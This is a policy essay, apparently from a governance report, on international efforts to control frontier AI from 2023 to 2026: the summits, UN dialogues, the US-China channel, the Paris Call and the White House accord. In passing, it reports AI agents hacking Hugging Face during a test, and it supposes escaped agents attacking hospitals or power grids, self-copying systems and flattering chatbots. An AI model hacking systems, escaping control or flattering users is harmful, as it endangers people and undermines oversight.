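People who wanted the summits to control frontier AI can fairly complain that the meetings have moved to other subjects. Leaders have two days, and discussing farming apps or retraining leaves them less time to decide what to do with a model that fails its safety tests. Most of the new subjects could already be discussed elsewhere. Schneider (2026), in *From New Delhi to Geneva*, lists several existing platforms for discussing AI governance and sharing good practice, including the UN's Internet Governance Forum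 and the OECD. Before Bletchley Park, governments had no regular meeting at this level on the dangers of the most capable models, and it is not clear that they have one now.

The first argument for the wider agenda is that many countries were missing in 2023. Three African states endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and twelve are on the embassy's list for New Delhi. Brookings attributes the change to a widespread desire to share in AI and a fear that cost, regulation or unsuitable products will shut people out. A government with no frontier developer and few data centres can do very little about loss of control, but it will send a minister to a meeting about problems it can influence, such as whether its schools have software in the right language.

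Thomas Schneider, a Swiss ambassador who is helping to prepare the Geneva summit, has another argument for breadth. He compares AI to engines, which nobody expects a single institution to govern. Thousands of technical, legal and social norms, developed over two centuries, cover the machines, roads, drivers and accident victims, and he argues that AI will need the same patchwork. The comparison fits most AI. But Schneider also points out that rules for aircraft are more uniform than rules for cars because aircraft cross borders. Frontier models, the subject of the Bletchley summit, are much more like aircraft.

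The defence fits New Delhi better than Paris. UVEK and EDA noted that industrialised countries dominated the Paris summit, as they had the first two, and that apart from India few representatives came from the global South. France therefore changed the subject before it had brought in a wider range of countries. The investment announcements suggest a simpler reason for the change, which is that France wanted to attract investment.

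A wider agenda can still have substance. The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries extra time and money, and in return they accepted binding limits. At New Delhi, governments noted a charter on access to AI that had no money attached, and they asked nothing of anyone in return. A future summit could offer countries computing power and training if they agree to common rules on dangerous models. That deal would be hard to negotiate, but it would at least give the wider agenda a purpose. A less ambitious host could hold a small meeting on frontier models alongside the large one, as Britain did in November 2023.

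Some of the drift away from safety would have happened under any host. Donald Trump took office three weeks before the Paris summit. Three days after the summit, Britain removed "safety" from its own institute's name, though it had no French or Indian agenda to satisfy. By then many governments saw AI mainly as a source of growth and power.

### The same years in military AI

Another series of summits offers a rough check, because its hosts changed while its subject stayed the same. The Netherlands and South Korea started this series on the responsible use of AI by armed forces, which the Bletchley Declaration does not cover.

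| Meeting | Text | Endorsements |
|---|---|---|
| The Hague, February 2023 | Call to Action | About 60 countries, including the United States and China |
| Seoul, September 2024 | Blueprint for Action | About 60, including the United States but not China |
| A Coruña, Spain, February 2026 | Pathways to Action | 35 of the 85 countries present, without the United States or China |

The Hague text was a general appeal for responsible use. The Seoul blueprint was more specific and called for human control over decisions on using nuclear weapons. At A Coruña, governments considered 20 principles, including human responsibility for weapons that use AI, clear chains of command, thorough testing, and sharing information about national oversight where security allows. None of the three texts is binding.

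Reuters reported from A Coruña that the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which governments want responsible limits but do not want to restrict themselves while Russia and China move fast. Others there said strained relations between the United States and Europe had made some countries wary of signing anything jointly.

The United States and China both declined to endorse the A Coruña text in early February 2026, even though that summit had kept to its subject. Two weeks later, both endorsed the New Delhi declaration. The same two governments were in office, so a general dislike of summits cannot explain the difference. The most likely explanation is the content of the two texts. Military matters are more sensitive than most, but the A Coruña principles were fairly mild, and both governments still declined them. That makes it harder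 to be hopeful about a declaration with real limits on frontier AI.

### Geneva, June 2027

Switzerland will hold the fifth summit on 21 and 22 June 2027 at Palexpo, an exhibition centre in Geneva, back to back with AI for Good, an annual event run by the UN agency ITU. In August 2026 the Swiss government chose the theme "Bridging Innovation and Trust" and two priorities: AI as a driver of prosperity and progress for all, and the trustworthy, responsible and safe use of AI (Federal Council, 2026). It appointed Fabiola Gianotti, who ran CERN from 2016 to 2025, as its delegate to coordinate the preparations and carry out the government's objectives.

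The main event in Geneva should cost about 6 million francs. According to UVEK and EDA, Britain spent about 43 million francs on Bletchley Park, and France spent €13 million, excluding security, on Paris. The two ministries attribute Geneva's lower cost mainly to holding the summit next to AI for Good, and partly to inviting ministers rather than heads of government, who need more security. They concede that Bletchley Park and Paris drew far more attention than Seoul, which they class as a ministerial meeting. But Seoul produced the company commitments, so a summit of ministers need not achieve less.

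A draft budget from December 2025 allots 85,000 francs to working groups preparing the substance of the summit, and 375,000 to two lunches and three coffee breaks for some 2,200 people. The comparison is a little unfair because the budget leaves out officials' salaries. Sponsors are to cover part of the cost. Under the terms at that stage, a company paying at least 250,000 francs would get a place on a panel in the official programme and two seats at a dinner for important guests. The government has since said that sponsors will have no influence on the agenda or the political results.

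The most promising Swiss aim is to create "stable and effective processes" for international dialogue, which NDTV reported in July that Albert Rösti, the minister in charge, wants. Global Network Initiative's *Collective Stewardship* (2026) describes a workshop in May where Swiss officials said they were considering how to make the summits permanent without duplicating the UN's own dialogue on AI. Participants from five regions suggested a public register listing a named owner and a date for each commitment, a review between summits, and some form of independent monitoring.

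A register would be cheap, and it would directly address the summits' worst problem, which is that participants forget what was done at earlier ones. Somebody outside the host government would need to keep it, because a register that each host could quietly drop would be no better than the present arrangement. The United Arab Emirates is due to take over as host in 2028, and Japan has expressed interest in a later year.

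It is still unclear how much the Geneva summit will do about extreme risks. In September Rösti described its main goal as showing that Switzerland offers the best conditions for investing in AI, according to Netzwoche's *Bundesrat Albert Rösti und Digitalswitzerland machen die Schweiz fit für den KI-Gipfel* (2026). He wants minimal regulation. In October, members of all six groups in the National Council, the lower house of parliament, argued that being a good host was not enough. They demanded more resources, an explicit goal of verifiable results, and a summit centred on global risks, according to Swissinfo's *Schweiz soll Risiken bei KI-Gipfel 2027 in Genf ins Zentrum stellen*.

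On 13 November the Swiss government opposed a motion for international rules on severe AI risks, though it partly shared the aim, as Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reported. Later that month it accepted the cross-party motions, without giving a reason. According to cash.ch's *Bundesrat nimmt Forderung nach Führung bei KI-Sicherheit an*, these would require Switzerland to work actively at Geneva for internationally agreed minimum standards on the extreme risks of the most capable models, based on what those models can do. Switzerland would also have to support an international network that provides shared safety standards and independent evaluation and verification.

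This is closer to the appeals of 2023 than anything in the Paris or New Delhi declarations. Gerhard Andrey, a Green member who helped write the motions, argues in Inside IT's *Parldigi direkt* that Geneva could become for AI what Basel is for large banks, the place where countries negotiate rules for the biggest risks. He also wants a Swiss institute that now tests cybersecurity to become an independent tester of AI. The Basel comparison is hopeful because the banking standards are not legally binding either, yet many countries have written them into law. But central banks and regulators run the Basel process year-round, with a permanent secretariat.

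The motions become binding only if both chambers of parliament pass them, and even then they oblige the government only to try. The National Council decides next.

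## Who has to be in the room: all states, willing states, or the United States and China

By the autumn of 2026, governments were discussing the dangers of AI in three groups outside the summit series. The United Nations had brought in all its members, a few dozen willing states were working with some AI companies, and the United States and China were talking to each other. A bigger group can speak for more of the people AI affects. But the United States and China have most of the computers that train the leading models, and they can ignore what other countries decide.

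### A deadline for red lines, and a week at the UN

In September 2025 more than 200 scientists, former politicians and other public figures called on governments to agree on international red lines for AI by the end of 2026. A red line is a use or ability of AI that nobody may permit, whatever the benefit. The signers' examples included putting AI in command of nuclear weapons and letting systems copy themselves without human control. Most of the 2023 appeals set no deadline, so nobody could say when they had failed. With less than four weeks left before this one's deadline, governments have not agreed on a list of red lines.

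The UN took up the subject again a year later, with more urgency. That summer, during an OpenAI test, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) recounts what followed in the week of 21 September. On Monday the UN's scientific panel on AI warned that safeguards were "unravelling". On Tuesday Secretary-General António Guterres asked for "responsible pacing" of AI in his farewell address to world leaders, while Donald Trump rejected any international scheme to govern it. On Wednesday the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Hugging Face briefed the Security Council.

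The three executives asked for international cooperation, common standards for testing models and better disclosure of incidents. These requests are more specific than the one-sentence statement about extinction that Sam Altman and Dario Amodei signed in 2023, though none of them would by itself slow AI development.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, welcomed the week's speeches but thought they were not practical enough. He wanted every country to license AI systems before development and again before release, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, halt work on AI that improves itself, and bar companies that do not comply from its market. A country could do all of this without attending any meetings, but it would need a market that the companies would not give up, and few countries have one.

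Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI during the General Assembly's high-level week, compared with three in 2017, according to Head Topics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

### How much a limit would cover

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) cites figures from the UN panel's first report that help to compare the three groups. The United States has roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has about 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent.

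Suppose governments agreed to limit what anyone may train on these machines, and every state that joined kept its word.

| Who accepts the limit | Computing covered | Computing left outside |
|---|---|---|
| Every state | 100% | 0% |
| The United States and China | 90% | 10% |
| Every state except China | 85% | 15% |
| Every state except the United States | 25% | 75% |
| Every state except those two | 10% | 90% |

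A coalition of willing states without the United States and China therefore covers at most a tenth of the computing, and its share would shrink. If those two countries doubled their computing every year while the others added none, the share would fall below 3 per cent within two years.

A deal between two countries looks attractive by comparison, but it leaves out 10 per cent of the computing, which is still a lot. Epoch AI's inventory, described earlier, counted about 20 million frontier AI chips. If a tenth of those were outside the agreement and each performed as well as an H100, they could complete 200 simultaneous training runs of 10^25 operations in a month.

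Countries outside an agreement between the United States and China could also expand their computing power. If the two powers froze theirs and the rest of the world doubled its own every year, the rest would overtake China in seven months and the United States in just under three years. These countries would need to buy a great many chips, which come from a handful of countries. So a limit agreed by the United States and China would last only if the chip-making countries joined it or the two powers could control what those countries sold.

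This gives some smaller states more weight than their computing power alone would. The Netherlands has very little of the world's AI computing, but it is home to ASML, which makes the machines for printing advanced chips. A Dutch promise to sell these machines only to countries that keep to a limit would matter more than Dutch restraint in training models.

The panel's percentages are a rough guide at best, because they leave out clusters too small for the top 500, and better algorithms keep making small clusters more useful. A treaty would also have to specify whether a limit depends on where a data centre is or where its owner is based, because an American company can build its next one in the Gulf.

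### All states: Geneva in July

The UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. It was the first international AI forum to seat all 193 member states alongside companies, scientists and civil society. Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit* reports that Guterres later said 111 of the countries taking part had never before joined a debate on AI.

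Including low-income countries is practical as well as fair. An AI agent that escapes in California can attack a hospital in Malawi, which will probably get less help than a hospital in California would. Gill cites figures from the World Development Report 2026 that high-income countries have 500 teams for responding to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six. A country without such a team can't report an incident to anyone, so even a warning system that rich countries build for themselves would have gaps.

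But the members want different things. Before the Dialogue, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. In these, governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computers and institutions) first, while most other groups put safety first. The United States sent a White House adviser, who spoke about economic growth and adopting AI.

Tanner and colleagues also summarise policy experts' private discussion of the meeting. Several were optimistic, and more than one thought the meeting was the first real chance for governments of the global South to shape the rules. Others found the meeting's discussions abstract. The General Assembly has so far authorised only one more session, in New York in May 2027, so the Dialogue is even less permanent than the summit series it might have replaced.

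The UN's scientific panel has a three-year mandate. Its 40 members come from all five UN regions, and its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. In its first report, the panel found that the length of software tasks AI agents can handle was doubling every four to seven months, while reliable methods of control lagged behind. It also documented links between chatbots that flatter their users and severe harm to mental health.

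The chairs made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. Bengio's other report, which came out of Bletchley Park, follows the same rule. The two reports partly duplicate each other's work, but the UN's panel has the advantage that no single government pays for half its secretariat. It can also publish between annual reports, as it did with its warning in September.

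### Bridgetown: a framework within a year

Guterres returned to the subject on 23 November at the Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, which the UN and Barbados co-hosted. More than 250 people took part. The organisers had not planned a negotiated outcome, and the hosts closed the meeting with their own appeal.

According to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, Guterres asked states to agree within twelve months on a common framework for managing AI risks, open to every country and with "independent and credible oversight". Independent experts would examine advanced models, and countries would tell one another about serious incidents. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would give countries a structure for building their own safety institutions, and would not be a treaty or a regulation.

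According to WAM (2026), the news agency of the United Arab Emirates, Guterres wanted comparable assessments and common terms so that different national systems could work together. The framework would not make every country regulate in the same way, which seems the right level of ambition for 193 states. If a laboratory in Nairobi and one in Oslo mean the same thing by "loss of control", each can use the other's warning even if their countries' laws differ.

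Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, thought an AI laboratory should pay if its agent hacks a Barbadian bank, and that any contract her government signs to buy AI should let it switch the AI off. A government can get such a clause without a treaty if the seller agrees to it. Barbados is too small a customer to insist on one alone, but thirty countries buying together might be able to.

Funding is less certain. Guterres has proposed a fund to help countries build AI capacity, with an initial target of about $3 billion, but the hosts named no donors. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will be responsible for the deadline.

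Guterres's other campaign, for a ban on autonomous weapons, is a discouraging precedent. In 2023 he asked states to finish the ban by 2026. Shortly before the Bridgetown meeting, they only extended the talks until 2028, according to Berliner Zeitung. A forum that includes all states also includes those with the most to lose from a rule, and it usually produces a delay or a weak text. Neither the United States nor China is known to have promised anything at Bridgetown.

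### China's organisation, and an American counterpart

China says it wants the UN at the centre of AI governance, but it is also building a body of its own. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in 2025. In July 2026, at a conference in Shanghai, 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it. Shanghai is the likely headquarters.

Chinese officials describe the organisation as a way for countries to deepen their cooperation on innovation. A government that wants cheap models and help using them may find this a better offer than anything at Bridgetown. The organisation looks much weaker as a means of controlling frontier AI. Even if every state except the United States eventually joined, a limit agreed there would cover a quarter of the leading supercomputers, and nothing in the officials' description suggests they are considering such a limit.

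The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works to secure the supply of chips, AI and rare minerals. It had 24 signatories after its second summit in June. The United States also persuaded 34 other countries to sign a statement supporting a pro-growth approach to AI. These groups overlap with the ones concerned about safety. Germany, Kazakhstan and the Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and signed a call for control of frontier models in September. The overlap makes it hard to infer a government's priorities from what it signs, but states that belong to both kinds of group could carry a safety proposal from one to the other.

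### Willing states: the call from Norway and Finland

The Norwegian prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and the Finnish president, Alexander Stubb, launched that call on 21 September. The text in President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) bears the names of 22 leaders and ministers, from 20 states and the European Commission. By late November, according to Gill, 32 states and the Commission had signed. They make three requests:

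1. Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, with "mandatory pre-deployment testing" and enough access for independent evaluators.
2. Governments and regional bodies should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure every region has access to scientific expertise.
3. UN members should "explore creating an international institution" that can set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross certain thresholds of capability.

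It's odd for heads of government to ask companies for mandatory tests, since only a legislature can make tests mandatory and most of these leaders have some influence over one.

Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency, according to News' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026). OpenAI, Guterres and the Elders made the same comparison in 2023. Guterres said that year that only member states could create such an agency, and now a group of them, including Germany, Canada, Australia and South Africa, wants to explore the idea. This is progress towards one of the 2023 appeals, though exploring the idea commits them to very little.

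The third request contains a useful new idea. The summits meet when the host's calendar allows, while models improve every few months. Under the Nordic proposal, states would meet when a model became able to do something dangerous. Someone would have to measure and announce that, however, and Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) notes that the leaders specified no thresholds and that the United States, China, Britain and France were all missing from the first list.

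Matthias Spielkamp, who runs the Berlin campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that negotiating a worldwide agreement wastes time because it takes years, during which the companies can carry on. He says the EU and the United States could act now by enforcing European law and existing laws against hacking, with prison for executives or fines in the billions.

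He is right that prosecutors could move faster than diplomats, and the hack of Hugging Face would be an obvious place to start. But a law against hacking applies after the break-in, and a fine would not help much if the first serious accident were also the worst. Governments could also prosecute and negotiate at the same time, since the police who would investigate a hack are not the people negotiating at the UN.

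### The Paris Call, promise by promise

Seven weeks later Emmanuel Macron brought together about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many by video, to agree on the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) presents the agreement as a continuation of earlier work, including the Seoul commitments and the Nordic call. The signers promise a "structured framework for cooperation" with three parts. Arab 48's *مخاوف من فقدان السيطرة على الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026) describes these parts most fully, and the table adds the questions someone would need to ask to check each promise.

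| Promise | What the signers undertake | What a checker would need to ask |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation | Develop a common framework and technical standards, let outsiders evaluate advanced models, and publish results that are not sensitive in a uniform format | Who picks the evaluators? Who decides what is sensitive? Would a bad result delay a release? |
| Incident alerts | Improve early warning and share information on serious incidents, especially cyber attacks and loss of control | Within how many hours, and to whom? |
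| Accountability and shutdown | Disclose a model's abilities, limits and known risks, and develop ways to turn a model off when necessary | Who decides that it is necessary? |

Uniform publication could be the most useful of these because the companies' safety policies are hard to compare. If developers published comparable test results in one place, a journalist or a small government could see which model was riskier without hiring experts.

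A company's ability to shut down its models depends on how it distributes them. OpenAI runs its models on servers it controls and can stop serving them. Mistral publishes some of its models for anyone to download, and Hugging Face hosts many such models from other developers. Neither company can switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so a promise to shut down an open model means very little unless the developer decides before release that a shutdown will never be needed.

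*AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists the first signers as six countries (France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain) and ten companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Hugging Face, Cohere, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia). Several research and campaign groups also signed. *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (Haber, 2026) names SaferAI among them, which gave the companies' safety policies low marks.

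Google, Meta, China and the United States stayed out, although the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the meeting. The leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone attended without being among the first to sign. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that states could take different approaches to monitoring models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026). Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, wanted to make AI a priority when Britain chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so it is a better place to reach them than another declaration by willing states.

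Support grew quickly at first. Two weeks after the meeting, Macron told the Bridgetown summit that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed. The number of governments had tripled, but few more companies had joined.

CeSIA, a French safety group that helped to organise the red-lines appeal, objected that the Paris Call has no real force, and the evidence so far supports this. Stanciuc notes that there are no shared limits on risk, and Libnanews found neither a timetable nor penalties in the French presidency's announcement. In one respect the call is weaker than the Seoul text, in which companies including Google, Meta and China's Zhipu promised to stop work on a model that was too dangerous.

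A defender could answer that the Seoul promise to stop has held up poorly, and that companies are more likely to keep a promise to publish test results and send warnings. Publishing policies was the part of the Seoul commitments that most companies carried out, which is some evidence for this. An early alert about a new kind of attack would help whoever received it, even if companies faced no penalty for staying silent.

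Macron argued in his message to Bridgetown, reported in dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*, that companies should have to agree to the principles before they get access to markets. Like the trade ban in the Montreal Protocol, this would supply the penalty that is missing from the racing game. France can't impose this condition alone, because access to the European market for AI depends largely on EU law. The EU had no official representative at Macron's meeting, but von der Leyen signed the Nordic call, so the Commission may be open to the idea. The condition would affect Google and Meta, which both sell heavily in Europe. It would have much less effect on a Chinese developer that sells mostly at home, and none on a model that a company builds but never releases.

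### The two leading powers before 2026

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They compared their views but issued no joint statement. That November, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons.

The Lima statement was easy to make, and shallow in Downs and colleagues' sense, because neither government was known to be planning to let a machine decide whether to use nuclear weapons. It is still the clearest thing the two countries have said together about AI, since a commander either can or cannot be bypassed, whereas almost any policy can be called "responsible". However, outsiders cannot check whether either country complies, because no nuclear power will show a rival how its launch orders work.

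### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* found no explicit mention of the technology contest between the two countries in either side's account of the meeting. In July, though, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman referred to an "important consensus" the two leaders had reached on AI, without saying what it was, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026).

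The September agreement is better documented. Xi paid a state visit to Washington the same week that the company heads spoke at the UN. According to the White House fact sheet, quoted in The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), the two countries set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange due by November, and agreed to create a channel for incidents. Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports the same two points in *Urgent* (2026). The White House writes "super intelligence" where Xinhua writes "artificial intelligence", but the accounts do not otherwise conflict.

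According to China's commerce ministry, cited in Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and Bessent lead the dialogue because they already lead the trade talks, and they had held a first session by the time of the announcement. This puts senior people who meet often in charge, but it also ties AI safety to tariffs and soybeans, so a trade dispute could interrupt the dialogue.

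The incident channel, often called a hotline, is still mostly a plan. According to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026), the White House gave no starting date. It also left unclear which incidents would justify using the channel and what each side would tell the other.

Suppose an AI agent on an American company's servers breaks into a Chinese electricity network. Engineers in Shanghai see an attack coming from the United States. If an American official can explain within an hour that a test has gone wrong and the company has cut the agent off, Beijing has less reason to strike back. But a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. To be believed, the Americans would have to share evidence such as the agent's logs, which might reveal how the company's best model works.

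Trump does not seem ready for that. "I'm not looking to open it up," he told reporters after the summit, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that the United States led by a year or more and would not be "putting on brakes", because China wanted to stop American progress. In the stag hunt from the first section, a side should slow down only if it thinks the other probably will too, and Trump's public remarks gave Xi reason to think the United States will not.

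Bessent has said more about what the two sides could discuss. Yeni Şafak's *China hails US AI dialogue as pathway for global governance* reports that he mentioned autonomous agents that nobody can control, and the spread of cyber and biological weapons skills to non-state groups. These are sensible places to start because neither country gains if a terrorist builds a virus. The nuclear powers began similarly, by agreeing to keep nuclear weapons from spreading while they kept building their own.

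### The case against leaving it to two

The United States and China can negotiate with each other faster than 193 states can, and they have nine tenths of the leading computing capacity. If the aim is to limit frontier models, any agreement without them will fail, and an agreement between them alone would achieve most of that aim for a while.

Still, other countries have good reasons to dislike a pact between the United States and China. Guterres warned at Bridgetown that the capacity to turn AI into a weapon is concentrated in two countries and a few companies, and called this "an extremely dangerous development". Such a pact could make AI safer but also keep everyone else dependent on the two countries. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan for a similar reason in 1946. States that feel shut out might also build or host the computing that the pact forbids. They would find it harder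 to object if the pact also offered them something they wanted, such as access to safe models or a share of the fund, which currently has no donors.

The more immediate problem is that neither the United States nor China wants a limit. Their dialogue covers information and emergencies, and both governments can take part in it while they keep racing. The willing states can't force them to stop, but they can prepare for one of them to change its mind by agreeing on tests, definitions and ways of reporting incidents that both could adopt quickly. Scientists and diplomats did much of this preparation for the ozone layer before governments accepted any cuts.

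### The accord at the White House

Four days after Xi's visit ended, Trump and six technology executives signed a one-page voluntary code for American companies, the *White House Accord on Super Intelligence*. The companies were Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), from a conservative outlet, quotes much of the text. Each company is to take four steps:

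1. Monitor the abilities and behaviour of its models during training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and make sure they "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".
2. Give an internal team the power to check that these controls work and that somebody fixes any faults.
3. Bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator to assess the same things.
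4. Have an independent committee of the board receive the reports and oversee the repairs.

The companies also agreed to meet to set standards and best practices. Three of the four steps concern oversight, where the companies' own safety policies were weak. If all six companies appointed auditors and committees, that would be a definite improvement, and outsiders could see whether they had.

The sentence about hacking is also easier to check than most of the promises companies have made at summits. A firm usually finds out eventually if someone has broken into its network, while a company can argue for months over whether a risk was "severe".

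| | Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | White House accord, 29 September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading American developers | Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI |
| Governments | 6 at first, 18 two weeks later | The United States |
| Outside check | Independent evaluation, with non-sensitive results published | External auditor or evaluator reporting to the company's board |
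| Serious incidents | Share alerts with others | Find and fix problems inside the company |
| Turning a model off | Develop ways to do it | Not among the four steps |
| Penalty | None announced | None |

NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026) notes that the accord does not settle who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. A company that picks and pays its own auditor can replace one that finds too many problems. According to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026), Elon Musk, who signed for xAI, called the arrangement "grading each other's homework" and thought this was better than each company grading its own. Senator Mark Warner, the vice-chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, said Trump was not serious about the risks.

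Trump called the accord "morally binding". He said he would name someone to oversee it and suggested a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). Amodei signed too, but told reporters afterwards that ways to address the risks were "still under discussion".

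The day before the meeting, OpenAI announced that it was holding back a model, Astra 6.1, because it had failed the company's own safety tests. That was the right decision, but the accord would not have required it. Its four steps oblige a company to find and repair faults, but not to keep a faulty model off the market in the meantime.

The signers also wrote that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The United States could pass such a law without any other country's agreement. The law would apply to companies in the country with three quarters of the leading computing power, a larger share than all other governments could cover by agreeing among themselves.
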